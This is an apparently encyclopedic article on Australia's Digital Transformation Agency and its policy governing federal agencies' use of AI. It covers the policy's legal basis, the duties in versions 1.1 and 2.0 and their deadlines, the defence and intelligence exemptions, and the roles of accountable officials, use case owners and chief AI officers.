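# Australia's Digital Transformation Agency and its policy on government use of AI

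## The agency and the origins of its AI policy

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the Australian Government on digital policy and on which digital projects to fund. It also issues the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, the rules that most federal agencies follow when they use artificial intelligence (AI). The policy took effect on 1 September 2024. Version 2.0 has applied since 15 December 2025, and most of its new duties fall due on 15 December 2026.

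The policy is an instruction from the government to its own agencies, not an Act of Parliament, and it places no direct duties on private companies. Its effect therefore depends a good deal on what the DTA is and what it can make other agencies do.

### From a web office to an overseer of digital spending

The agency began in 2015 as the Digital Transformation Office, set up to make online government services easier to use. The DTA succeeded it on 14 October 2016, according to Wikipedia's *Digital Transformation Agency*. FST Media reported at the time that the new agency's brief also included government-wide policy on buying information and communications technology (ICT), and that Nerida O'Loughlin, a former deputy secretary of the communications department, became interim chief executive on 24 October.

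The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) then went through several years of change. Its *Annual Report 2017–18* lists a new portfolio (a department and the smaller bodies that answer to the same ministers), a new legal form and wider duties, as well as rapid changes of priorities and leadership in 2017–18 alone. In 2021 the government moved the DTA from the Social Services portfolio to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A year later, the new prime minister, Anthony Albanese, moved it to Finance within hours of swearing in his first ministry, according to iTnews' *DTA to move from PM&C to Finance*.

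The agency was only briefly in the prime minister's portfolio, but the move there came with a lasting change of role. IDM's *DTA joins forces with Finance* quotes Peter Alexander, then acting chief executive, as saying that a place at the centre of government would help the agency lead advice on digital investment, including recommending which competing proposals to fund. The agency kept that work when it moved to Finance, and it is now closer to an overseer of digital spending than to the web design office it was in 2015.

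Its present functions date from the Federal Register of Legislation's *Order to identify the Minister responsible for the Digital Transformation Agency* (2021), made on 15 April of that year. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) sets them out. The DTA is to:

- lead strategy and policy on shared ICT investments and digital services;
- develop, deliver and monitor government-wide strategies, policies and standards for digital and ICT investment;
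- coordinate and oversee digital projects across their life cycle;
- manage government-wide digital procurement;
- advise the minister on investment proposals;
- take on other relevant tasks that the minister may require.

AI does not appear in the list. The AI policy fits most naturally under the second function, though the last would cover almost anything.

Most of the DTA's practical influence comes from its oversight of digital spending. Under its investment oversight framework, it checks digital proposals against government-wide standards before ministers consider them, then agrees with the proposing agency on a plan for tracking the project once it is funded. Pollock (2026) reported in *DTA*, a trade-press article on the DTA's annual review of major projects, that 103 projects with a combined value of more than A$9.7 billion were under way across 43 agencies. An agency that wants a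 large new system therefore has good reason to cooperate with the DTA. The DTA has less leverage when staff switch on an AI feature in software their agency already pays for, since that may not require a funding proposal.

### Size and leadership

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) is small for a body with such a wide remit, and it is shrinking. *Entity resources and planned performance* (2026), the agency's part of the May 2026 budget papers, shows average staffing falling by about 17 per cent, from 328 in 2025–26 to 273 in 2026–27, the year when most of the AI policy's new duties fall due. Parliament's direct funding for the agency's running costs stays roughly level, at A$54.0 million in 2025–26 and A$54.9 million in 2026–27. The total resourcing of A$767 million given in the same papers is a poor guide to how much the agency has to spend, because most of it sits in special accounts,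 which include cash that only passes through the DTA.

Chris Fechner became chief executive on 13 October 2021 after senior digital posts in the Queensland and New South Wales governments, and Pollock's report shows him still at the agency in February 2026. He sent the 2024–25 annual report to Senator Katy Gallagher, the minister for finance, women, the public service and government services. At 30 June 2025 the agency had two main divisions. Lucy Poole led strategy and policy, which included a branch for AI technical standards, and Wayne Poels led investment advice and purchasing. AI was one of several responsibilities, and none of the agency's twelve performance measures for 2024–25 mentions it by name.

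### What makes the DTA's policies binding

The DTA is an executive agency, a body that the Governor-General creates, and can abolish, by order under the Public Service Act 1999. It is not a statutory regulator of AI, and its functions include no power to fine another agency, order it to switch off a system or rule on a citizen's complaint.

The obligation to follow the agency's policies comes from a different statute, the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which is the main law on how federal bodies govern themselves and handle public money. Section 21 requires the head of a non-corporate Commonwealth entity, usually a departmental secretary or chief executive, to govern it in a way that is not inconsistent with the policies of the Australian Government. This duty covers any policy the government has adopted, whichever agency wrote it. An agency head who neglects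 the AI policy can expect difficult questions from ministers, auditors and parliamentary committees, but not a fine.

Everything here turns on the type of body, so the federal terms matter:

- A **non-corporate Commonwealth entity** is legally part of the Commonwealth, with no separate legal personality. Departments belong here, as does the Australian Taxation Office. So does the DTA itself, which the government directory's entry, *Digital Transformation Agency*, puts in this class. The AI policy binds these bodies, with exceptions.
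- A **corporate Commonwealth entity** has its own legal personality and can own property and sign contracts in its own name. The national broadcaster, the ABC, is one. Section 21 does not reach these bodies; a government policy becomes compulsory for them only if the finance minister makes a separate order. The DTA encourages them to follow the AI policy but does not require it.
- A **Commonwealth company** is a company under ordinary company law that the Commonwealth controls, such as the electricity generator Snowy Hydro.

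The Australian Public Service (APS) is the federal civil service, made up of the people whom agencies employ under the Public Service Act. Some corporate entities also employ APS staff, including the National Disability Insurance Agency, which funds support for people with disability. An official there may do much the same work as a colleague in a department but fall outside the compulsory part of the AI policy.

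### The principles behind the policy

The DTA's AI policy built on earlier work. In 2019 the federal industry department published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles for business and government. Nearly everything that Australian governments have since written about their own use of AI refers back to them. The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* lists the principles, and the right-hand column below puts each one in plain terms.

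| Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment |
| Human-centred values | They should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to decide for themselves |
| Fairness | They should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly |
| Privacy protection and security | They should respect privacy and keep data secure |
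| Reliability and safety | They should work reliably for their intended purpose |
| Transparency and explainability | People should be able to find out when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them |
| Contestability | People whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results |
| Accountability | The people responsible for each stage of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable, with human oversight |

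Few officials would object to any of these principles, but they are difficult to apply because they contain no thresholds. An official could not determine from the fairness principle whether a tool for sorting grant applications is fair enough to use, and two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same product while both sincerely claiming to comply. The work of 2023 and 2024 was largely an attempt to turn the principles into something an agency could carry out and an outsider could check.

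### The taskforce and the national framework

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) developed its AI policy mainly through the AI in Government Taskforce, which ran from September 2023 to June 2024. The DTA led the taskforce jointly with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which handled AI policy for the whole economy, and the staff were on loan from 12 Australian Public Service agencies. The DTA's *Context, data and rationale* describes the taskforce's main surviving product, a draft procedure for assessing a single use of AI against the ethics principles. The taskforce consulted interested agencies on the draft over several rounds, and 21 agencies tested it from September to November 2024.

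The draft turned the principles into practical questions for officials, who had to explain how they would define and measure fairness, how they would uphold privacy and human rights obligations, who would be accountable, and what testing, monitoring and human intervention would keep the system reliable. This is more demanding than a general promise to be fair, but the agency still chooses its own definition of fairness, and the quality of the assurance depends on that definition.

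While the taskforce was finishing its work, the federal, state and territory governments agreed on the national framework in June 2024. Assurance here means the checks that give a government grounds for confidence that an AI system works as it should and stays within the law and the ethics principles. The framework matches practices to each of the eight principles, and it rests on five "cornerstones", or mechanisms for putting the principles into effect:

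- governance, which covers who in an organisation decides about AI and who answers for it;
- data governance, or the quality and handling of the data on which a system depends;
- a risk-based approach, so that a system which could do serious harm gets closer scrutiny than one that tidies up meeting notes;
- standards, meaning the use of agreed technical and management standards in place of home-made ones;
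- procurement, because governments buy much of their AI from outside suppliers and have to write their expectations into the contract.

These are mechanisms that governments "should consider". The framework gave nine governments common terms and let each decide what to make compulsory.

The federal government made that decision in the DTA's policy. The agency took back sole charge of the work when the taskforce closed, and the policy took effect on 1 September 2024, as the test of the assessment procedure was beginning. The first version therefore placed duties on agencies as a whole, chiefly to name responsible officials and publish statements about their use of AI. Assessment of individual uses became compulsory only in version 2.0. The DTA had also run a government-wide trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, and said in its annual report that the trial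 had informed parts of the policy.

### Why public trust became the official reason

In its summary of the 2024 policy, the Australian Government explained why it acted on its own agencies first. Its consultations on safe and responsible AI had found that the public expected government to be an exemplar in using the technology, and that trust in AI and in government's use of it was low, which "acts as a handbrake on adoption". Agencies also differed widely in how ready they were to manage the risks. The government therefore concluded that it should meet a higher standard of ethical behaviour than others.

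On this reasoning, agencies that adopt strict rules earn citizens' trust and can then use AI more. Australians had recent reason to be wary because of Robodebt, the unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, on which a royal commission had reported in 2023. But a consultation is weak evidence that distrust was limiting government use of AI, because its respondents choose to take part. Even a representative poll showing low trust would not establish that distrust had stopped any particular agency from using AI. Officials may have held back for other reasons, such as tight budgets, poor data or uncertainty about the law.

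If anything was holding agencies back from using AI, it was not very effective. *The growth of AI use amongst government agencies* (Haddon, 2026) gives 36 federal entities that reported using AI in 2022–23 and 56 in 2023–24, a rise of more than half in the year before the policy began. The second figure comes from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits every federal body. Information Age's *Govt agencies ramp up AI but no policies in place* described the same 56 as "more than double" the previous year's number, which cannot be right if that number was 36. It also reported that at least 20 of the 56 had no policies governing their use of AI, a gap that the DTA's rules filled.

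### How widely agencies use AI now

Those counts are now out of date, and the latest broad figure is much higher. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports that 87 per cent of Australian Government agencies use AI, based on the National Archives' 2025 survey of how agencies manage information. Only 15 per cent applied it to information management.

AI use has clearly spread a long way since 2024, but the old and new figures do not give a rate of growth. The ANAO counts 244 audited entities for 2023–24, including companies and subsidiaries, and 56 is about 23 per cent of that total. The Archives surveys a different group of bodies and asks them different questions. An agency might also answer yes because a few staff have a chat assistant, or because AI helps to select tax returns for audit.

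The best recent evidence on how agencies use AI covers the largest ones. In the first half of 2026, auditors read the public AI statements of the biggest federal bodies for the ANAO's *Interim report key financial controls of major entities 2025–26*. The common uses were modest: automating routine administrative tasks, running a first analysis over large datasets to inform decisions or research, and retrieving information. The statements varied in detail and gave the public no clear and consistent description of how each entity used AI, the auditors found, so they cannot be compiled into a reliable inventory.

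The tally of 56 entities is an even weaker guide to how much AI each one uses. It counts the Australian Taxation Office as one entity, though an audit published in 2025 found 43 AI models in production there, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*.

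## Whom the policy binds, what it requires and by when

The two versions of the policy differ most in what an agency must do about each use of AI. Version 1.1, the first to take effect, required very little for individual uses. Version 2.0 requires much more, but gives agencies until April 2027 to meet the requirements for systems they already run.

### Version 1.1: a name and a statement

In version 1.1 of the policy, the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) grouped its principles and requirements under an "enable, engage and evolve" framework. "Enable" was about preparing agencies for AI, and "engage" was about using it responsibly. Katy Gallagher's *New Policy for the Use of AI in Government* (2024), the press release for the launch, explains "evolve" as staying flexible as the technology changes, helped by feedback from across government.

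The framework alone gave officials little to act on. Agencies had two main firm obligations. Each agency had 90 days, until 30 November 2024, to name one or more accountable officials, who answer for its implementation of the policy, and six months, until 28 February 2025, to publish a transparency statement explaining how it uses and governs AI.

Accountable officials also had a smaller duty to tell the DTA whenever their agency identified a new high-risk use of AI, as Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* when the policy was launched in August 2024. A matrix of likelihood and consequence helped officials decide which uses were high-risk, from moderate harm that was almost certain to severe harm that was unlikely but not rare. The duty was limited because version 1.1 did not require agencies to assess their uses of AI, so an agency that never looked for high-risk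 uses had nothing to report.

The rest of the policy was advice. iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI* noted that the policy "strongly recommended" staff training without requiring it. *Future ready deadline approaches for government to be AI trained*, by the law firm Mallesons, gave 28 February 2025 as the recommended date for both basic training for everyone and extra training for staff who buy, build or deploy AI systems.

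### What version 2.0 made compulsory

The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced version 2.0 of the policy on 2 December 2025, along with a new form for assessing AI uses and guidance on buying AI. The new version took effect on 15 December. It kept the duties to name officials and publish statements, but replaced the three-part framework with sections on strategy and oversight, preparedness and operations, and impact assessment.

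The biggest change in version 2.0 is that many of its duties apply to individual AI use cases, each a specific application of one or more AI systems to a task or objective. An organisation like the Australian Taxation Office, which has dozens of models, can no longer account for them only with a general statement and must also look at what it uses each one for.

Most of these duties apply only to in-scope use cases, which meet at least one of five criteria. One criterion is that the AI is designed to use personal data. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checkers and AI features in internet searches. It also excludes early experiments, provided they do not commit an agency to going ahead, risk harming anyone or add to privacy and security risks.

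The table below lists the main duties from both versions.

| Duty | Version that made it compulsory | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Name accountable officials | 1.1 | 30 November 2024 |
| Publish a transparency statement | 1.1 | 28 February 2025, then review at least yearly |
| Adopt a strategic position on AI and communicate it to staff | 2.0 | 15 June 2026 |
| Name an owner for each in-scope use case | 2.0 | 15 December 2026 |
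| Create an internal register of in-scope use cases | 2.0 | 15 December 2026, then share with the DTA every six months |
| Set up processes for responsible use | 2.0 | 15 December 2026 |
| Train all staff in responsible use | 2.0 (strongly recommended in 1.1) | 15 December 2026 |
| Begin assessing new use cases | 2.0 | 15 December 2026 |
| Check existing use cases and apply the policy to those in scope | 2.0 | 30 April 2027 |

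The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 12 January 2026 that all the remaining requirements would come into effect in December 2026. But the policy's own rules, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, set a final deadline of 30 April 2027 for existing uses that agencies have not yet assessed. A register created on time in December may therefore still be incomplete, because the agency can take another four and a half months to work out which of its older systems belong in it.

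The processes for responsible use are the least specific of the December duties. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations*, an agency needs at least a procedure for adopting AI use cases, a way to inform the staff who design them about the AI Ethics Principles, channels for staff and the public to report safety concerns, and a process for handling incidents. A small agency that uses little AI can amend its existing documents or assign someone to advise colleagues as questions come up. The accountable official decides whether the agency's processes are sufficient.

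Some of the DTA's most practical material remains optional. The policy strongly recommends, but does not require, the AI technical standard, which covers how to build and run a system, and the guidance on buying AI. It gives weaker backing to other material, such as the guidance on public chatbots, which agencies "should consider". An agency can therefore comply with the policy while building a system that does not meet the technical standard, as long as it completes the required assessment and treats the risks it finds.

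### The strategic position

By 15 June 2026, every agency that the policy binds had to develop a strategic position on adopting AI. This is the only new duty whose deadline has passed. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, the position must emphasise how the agency can identify and embrace AI opportunities, and the agency must communicate it clearly to staff. The agency can write a separate AI strategy, extend an existing one or produce something else, so the duty is easy to meet. Compliance is hard for outsiders to check because the agency does not have to publish the result.

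The order of the deadlines is a little odd for a policy on responsible use. Agencies had to set a strategic position on how they would adopt AI six months before they needed a process for approving particular uses. One sensible reason is that an agency that does not know what it wants from AI will struggle to say which uses it should prepare to assess. But the DTA also describes this part of the policy as enabling a "forward-leaning approach" to adoption, and the strategic position serves that aim more directly than it protects people from harm.

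The APS AI Tracker is a website that records changes to agencies' AI statements and uses AI models to summarise them. According to its page *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*, the commission, which regulates aged care, promised in early 2026 to add its strategic position to its statement by 15 June. The tracker recorded the change on 28 September, when the statement named the commission's Digital and Data Strategy 2026–2029 as the new position. The commission may still have met the policy's requirement, which was only to finish the strategy and tell its staff on time, but nobody could have known this from its public statement in July.

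### Training for every public servant

In November 2025, the government announced compulsory AI training as part of its plan to spread AI across the public service (GovTech Review, *APS to receive mandatory AI training*, 2025). The policy's training requirement covers all staff, including those who never knowingly use AI.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Guidance for staff training on AI* recommends that staff learn to recognise AI in everyday tools, write clear prompts and verify what a generative system produces. They should also know how to handle classified, personal and sensitive information, apply the ethics principles and remain accountable for work done with AI. The DTA's module covers all of this in 20 to 30 minutes. Agencies can use it as it is, change it or build it into another course, and they should consider whether staff need a yearly refresher.

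The half-hour module is long enough to teach staff not to paste a citizen's medical details into a public chatbot, but it does not prepare them to judge whether a model that flags suspicious benefit claims treats different groups fairly. Nor is it meant to cover how people develop such systems. Officials who buy or build them need more training, but the policy's only provision for them is that agencies "should" provide additional training as required. Accountable officials should monitor completion rates and give them to the DTA if it asks, though the guidance sets no minimum rate.

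### Whom the policy covers

Version 2.0 covers the same bodies as the previous version. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) makes the policy compulsory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities but only encourages corporate ones to apply it.

The government's plan for AI in the public service makes a similar split. It required non-corporate entities to appoint a chief AI officer, a senior official charged with promoting adoption, by July 2026, and strongly encouraged corporate entities to do so. Department of Finance figures reported in Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) show that 104 of 106 non-corporate entities had appointed one by 1 July, compared with 18 of 74 corporate entities. Corporate entities did not have to tell the department, so their figure may be too low, and neither figure measures compliance with the DTA's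 policy. Even so, the gap is so large that it would be optimistic to assume most corporate entities follow the DTA's policy voluntarily.

The exemptions for national security are firmer. The wording in version 1.1, which the DTA carried over in substance, begins: "This policy does not apply to the use of AI in the defence portfolio." It then exempts the national intelligence community, as section 4 of the Office of National Intelligence Act 2018 defines it. That takes in seven bodies as a whole:

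- the Office of National Intelligence;
- the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security;
- the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic security service;
- the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, which works overseas;
- the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation;
- the Defence Intelligence Organisation;
- the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission.

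The definition also covers the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs, the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC and the Department of Defence, but only their "intelligence role and functions". A chatbot that answers routine visa questions for Home Affairs would ordinarily fall under the policy, but a tool that the department's intelligence analysts use would not. The policy does not specify how to treat a system that serves both purposes, such as one that scores travellers for risk and also supplies leads to analysts.

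Exempt bodies may adopt parts of the policy voluntarily where this would not compromise national security capabilities or interests. The policy does not require them to write or publish a substitute.

### What Defence uses instead

In March 2026, the Department of Defence published its own substitute for the policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI at every stage of its life cycle. The department's short summary, *Artificial intelligence*, commits Defence to complying with Australian law and the country's international legal obligations, and to a risk-based approach that keeps individuals accountable for decisions and outcomes involving AI. The international obligations are a reasonable addition, since the rules of armed conflict have little bearing on civilian departments.

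The military policy may be weak on detail. Assaad and Goussac (2026), in *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, argued that it "reads more like a statement of intent" and that the difficulty would be putting it into practice. Assaad is an engineering academic at the Australian National University, and Goussac studies AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Statements of intent are common in AI policy, and the first version of the DTA's policy was close to one. The DTA has since added registers, named owners and due dates, none of which bind Defence.

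Defence also has a new chief AI officer. Chris Crozier, its chief information officer since 2023, told a parliamentary committee in the second half of 2026 that he had held the additional role for about 12 weeks, iTnews reported. The department's secretary and the Chief of the Defence Force had appointed him directly. Crozier described an "absolute acceleration" in Defence's adoption of AI over those three months, and said that he and colleagues had interviewed more than 60 people working on applying it there. Defence was relying on the Australian Signals Directorate, itself exempt, to arrange access to the most advanced commercial models. His account is good evidence that Defence is moving quickly and now has a better picture of its own projects, but it contains much less evidence about who can stop a project that goes wrong.

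### Is the exemption too wide?

The argument for an exemption is strongest where the policy would require agencies to share information. A public statement about how an intelligence service uses AI could reveal to an adversary what the service can detect, and a register sent to the DTA every six months would give another agency a list of sensitive systems. The core intelligence agencies also have their own watchdog, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, which can examine secret records.

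Brookes, however, wrote in 2024 that the exemption covered "dozens of entities", many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways. The intelligence community accounts for only about ten, so the total depends on how one counts the small bodies in the defence portfolio. The point about risk holds whatever the total, because mistakes in surveillance or targeting can deprive people of their liberty or their lives, and those affected may never learn that AI was involved.

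The better objection is that the policy exempts Defence as an organisation, whatever it uses AI for. A tool that sorts job applications for civilian posts in Defence raises much the same questions as one in the Department of Education, but the policy covers only the second. The exemption for the police and Home Affairs is narrower, covering only intelligence work. Crozier described his job as covering both "warfighting" and "business productivity", so Defence can evidently distinguish between the two. Several of the duties, such as staff training and internal assessment, would not require Defence to reveal anything to the public. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the whole policy to Defence's ordinary administration and let it keep a separate, classified register for its other uses of AI.

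### Are the deadlines too generous?

The DTA says the phased dates let agencies adopt the new arrangements to suit their operating environment and their experience with AI. This argument has some merit. A tribunal with a few dozen staff has no AI team, and the DTA published its assessment form less than two weeks before version 2.0 took effect. If every agency had needed to assess every system at once, many would probably have rushed through the forms and learned little.

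Most agencies were already using AI when the timetable began, according to a National Archives survey reported by IDM. The survey ran between September and December 2025 and received responses from 175 agencies. The timetable gives the longest grace period to these existing systems, which can already affect people.

The policy also leaves a gap for systems introduced shortly before the December deadline. Agencies do not have to begin assessing new uses until 15 December 2026, and they can leave unassessed existing uses until 30 April 2027. A tool that went live in November 2026 could therefore run for about five months before its agency had to decide whether the policy covered it. The DTA asks agencies to act sooner "if practicable" and suggests interim processes, but requires neither.

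Some agencies moved sooner. By March 2026 the corporate regulator had a register with named owners, an assessment process and compulsory training, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. It already had a senior executive in charge of data, analytics and AI, which a small agency would not have. The Department of Social Services took longer, and its January 2026 compliance table listed most of the new requirements as "in development", according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. A copy of the department's statement kept by ANU Cybernetics gives a target of 1 December 2026 for the assessment of AI use cases, two weeks before the deadline.

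A year seems fair for building a register and an assessment process from nothing, but it is harder to justify for a half-hour training module that the DTA had been recommending since 2024. For existing systems, the DTA could have set deadlines by risk, requiring agencies to check any system that influences decisions about individuals early and tools that summarise meetings later.

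## Accountable officials, use case owners and chief AI officers

Government rules on AI now create three roles in a federal agency: accountable official, accountable use case owner and chief AI officer. Each agency fills all three itself. It must tell the DTA who its accountable officials are and tell the Department of Finance who its chief AI officer is.

| | Accountable official | Accountable use case owner | Chief AI officer |
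|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | DTA policy, version 1.1 | DTA policy, version 2.0 | APS AI Plan |
| Answers for | Implementing the policy across the agency | Assessing and monitoring one in-scope use | Driving adoption and change |
| Minimum rank | None | None | Senior Executive Service |
| Can several people hold it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Due | 30 November 2024 | 15 December 2026 | 30 June 2026 |

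### The accountable official

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* lets agencies choose accountable officials from technology, business or policy areas. The officials should have enough authority and influence to drive the policy's implementation, but the standard does not define how much that is. Their seniority varies widely. The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages the government's debt, gave the role to its manager of data and digital solutions, according to ANU Cybernetics. IP Australia, which administers patents and trade marks, gave it to its deputy director general.

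Besides implementing the policy, the official must keep up with changes to it and take part in cross-government forums on AI, or send a delegate. The official is also the DTA's contact in the agency. Version 2.0 added a duty to respond when the DTA asks for information, which matters because the DTA does not have a regulator's powers.

Officials must still report to the DTA once their agency has decided to deploy a new use with a high inherent risk, meaning the risk with only standard controls in place. The notice should cover the type of AI, its intended application, how the agency reached the rating and any sensitivities. Officials must also report when a reassessment moves an existing use into or out of the high-risk category. The notices help the DTA keep track of high-risk uses across government and are not intended to stop an agency from going ahead. However, a notice sent after the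 decision to deploy leaves little time for anyone to suggest a different course.

Version 1.1 of the policy did not require anyone to be responsible for a particular AI system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, which accompanied that version, stated that the policy did not make these officials responsible for their agency's AI use cases. Agencies could add that responsibility, but where they did not, an official could meet every requirement without knowing who managed a particular system.

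### An owner for each use of AI

Version 2.0 fills most of this gap with accountable use case owners. An owner has to conduct an impact assessment, monitor and evaluate the use regularly, and revalidate the assessment when required. If the inherent risk is high, the owner must also carry out the extra steps the policy requires.

Owners of ordinary use cases should have the expertise to spot problems or be able to get it from others, while owners of high-risk use cases must be able to identify and manage the risks. All owners must be familiar with the ethics principles, the policy and the DTA's assessment form.

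Even so, the standard makes owners more clearly accountable for following a process than for its results. The accountability principle in Australia's AI Ethics Principles covers the outcomes of AI systems, but the owner's listed duties are to assess, monitor and revalidate. If the owner of the grants model did all of this and the model still ranked applicants unfairly, the standard does not make clear whether the owner would have failed. In its 2026 audit of IP Australia, the ANAO found that the agency's internal AI policy did not define who use case owners were or what they were responsible for. It suggested that the agency clarify owners' responsibilities for the outcomes of its systems. IP Australia had until December to name its owners, so it had not missed the deadline.

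General-purpose tools are harder to assign to an owner. The Digital Transformation Agency lets an agency treat a product such as Microsoft Copilot as one complex use, with safeguards that match its riskiest application, or split it into separate uses, each with its own owner. A single owner is simpler, but that person is accountable for how staff in every branch use the tool. An owner in the technology branch might not know, for example, that a team elsewhere had started using it to draft reasons for refusing applications.

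### When several people share a role

The standard gives agencies considerable freedom in how they assign both roles. The accountable official may be an individual or the chair of a body, and an agency can split the duties between several officials or have them share the role. Agencies can also split ownership of a use case, for example between a business area and a technology area, and the owner can change as a system moves from design to operation. Owners can delegate their "actions" to other suitable staff. The wording suggests that owners remain accountable for the tasks they delegate, but the standard does not say so explicitly.

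Many agencies have used this freedom. iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025) reported that the audit office and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had each made their chief operating officer and chief information officer jointly accountable. At the Department of Finance, the accountable officials were the two co-chairs of an AI committee.

The DTA has two accountable officials. Its public AI statement, which ANU Cybernetics reproduces on its page *Digital Transformation Agency*, gives some duties to each official and others to both. At some point the manager of the AI branch replaced the chief technology officer as one of the two, but the version current in May 2026 still assigned cross-government coordination to "the CTO". The branch manager presumably took over that work, so the error is minor, though slightly awkward for the agency that wrote the standard.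 Each AI use inside the DTA also has a system owner and an executive sponsor, who are jointly responsible for its safety, monitoring and legal compliance.

The DTA's rules, by design, do not always make one person responsible. Splitting responsibility by task does little harm, because it is still possible to identify who is responsible for each task. Within the DTA, for example, the chief operating officer monitors the policy's implementation. Joint responsibility for the same task is riskier, because each person can reasonably assume that the other is checking. The register may not resolve this, since its minimum fields include the owner's name and email address but not how two owners divide the work.

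The head of the agency remains answerable under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act however the agency divides the work, so a parliamentary committee always has one person to question. But a departmental secretary is unlikely to know when a particular model is going wrong, and the use case owner is supposed to be the one who does.

It can also be hard for outsiders to find out who holds a role. In a change recorded by ANU Cybernetics, the Treasury appears to have removed a reference to the chief information officer from its AI statement and written instead that it has appointed "an accountable official".

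### The chief AI officer

The *People* chapter of the APS AI Plan, published on the DTA's website, makes chief AI officers responsible for leading change in their agencies, while accountable officials handle the governance that the policy requires. Chief AI officers are to lead discussion of AI among staff, share guidance and examples, give "contestable advice" and oversee adoption and experiments.

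The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies, compares the chief AI officer to an accelerator and the accountable official to a brake. The chief AI officer pushes for more use of AI, within risk limits that the accountable official sets. The chief AI officer does not need technical expertise but must be a senior executive with the standing to challenge how the agency usually works. When a project meets "fear, uncertainty and doubt", colleagues should be able to turn to the chief AI officer, who is supposed to weigh the concerns against the possible benefits.

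Chief AI officers also connect their agencies to AI Delivery and Enablement, the Department of Finance division that leads the government's adoption effort. They tell the division which uses seem worth spreading, which obstacles they cannot remove themselves, and how much their agencies use AI and gain from it. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing note for a Senate hearing in February, shows that Paul Hubbard was both the division's acting head and Finance's interim chief AI officer.

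Finance's pack describes the accountable official slightly differently from the DTA. It lists that official as "responsible for high-risk use cases". Under the DTA's current standard, the accountable official reports such uses to the DTA, while the use case owner must carry out the required actions. Finance issued its pack in November 2025, shortly before version 2.0 took effect, which may explain the difference. An agency that relied on the pack alone could easily assign those actions to the wrong person.

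The DTA asks accountable officials to build a culture that "fairly balances" risk management and innovation, so the metaphor of them as a brake is also too simple. When an agency gives the two roles to different people, the chief AI officer's job is to promote AI, while the accountable official is expected to consider both risk and innovation.

*A new leadership role for a new era of public service*, a page on GovAI, the public service's shared AI platform, lists the bodies with a chief AI officer. They include the Department of Defence, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, which are all exempt from the DTA's policy. These four bodies may have strong internal controls, but the DTA does not require them to have an accountable official alongside the chief AI officer, who promotes AI.

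### Appointments at the deadline

Most agencies left the appointment late. By 22 May 2026, the Department of Finance knew of chief AI officers in only 37 of the 104 non-corporate entities that then had to appoint one, and in five corporate entities. Information Age (2026) reported that the total, including corporate entities, rose from 56 on 15 June to 113 on 29 June. By 1 July, all but two of the non-corporate entities had a chief AI officer, as did 18 corporate entities.

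Of the two missing agencies, the Inspector-General of Taxation expected to name someone later in July, and the National Environmental Protection Agency had come into existence only that day. On 20 November 2026, GovAI's list contained 123 bodies, including the inspector-general but still not the environmental agency.

Near-complete compliance is a real achievement, but it does not show what chief AI officers do in the role. Finance's pack describes their "primary job" as pushing opportunity, but few agencies seem to have created such a job. When iTnews asked 30 agencies about their plans in December 2025, 14 gave some detail. Seven had given or planned to give the role to an existing executive, three wanted a dedicated officer and four had not decided. Information Age understood that those who took on the role would get no extra pay, and that by the start of July the DTA had met the accountable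 officials but had not begun its expected meetings with chief AI officers.

Finance Minister Katy Gallagher told senators in late May that leadership on AI had been "patchy" across agencies. She wanted agencies to treat the new role as seriously as that of chief information officer. A named executive gives her someone to ask about slow progress, which is useful even if that person works on AI only part of the week. Making the role equal to that of chief information officer will be harder, because chief information officers usually have a budget and staff.

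### One person in both roles

Finance prefers agencies to appoint different people as chief AI officer and accountable official, but it lets smaller agencies and others combine the roles. Anyone who holds both must manage the tension of being "both advocate and guardian". Finance recommends that the agency explicitly state its expectations and its strategy for managing that tension. It does not specify what the strategy should contain or whether anyone outside the agency should see it.

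IP Australia gave both roles to its deputy director general, who had been accountable official since November 2024 and became chief AI officer in February 2026. The agency told auditors that appointing two people would create a "dichotomy" between driving AI adoption and answering for its risks, which would be inconsistent with the agency's risk framework and "positive risk culture".

The argument for combining the functions has some merit. An executive who will have to answer for a failed chatbot has a good reason to test it before launch, while an advocate with no responsibility for risk can leave that concern to a colleague. Two officials may also spend months arguing over a harmless tool. The United States has combined the functions too. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* reports that the 2023 executive order requiring federal agencies to appoint chief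 AI officers made them responsible for both promoting innovation and managing risk. This makes IP Australia's choice less unusual, although it does not show that the arrangement works.

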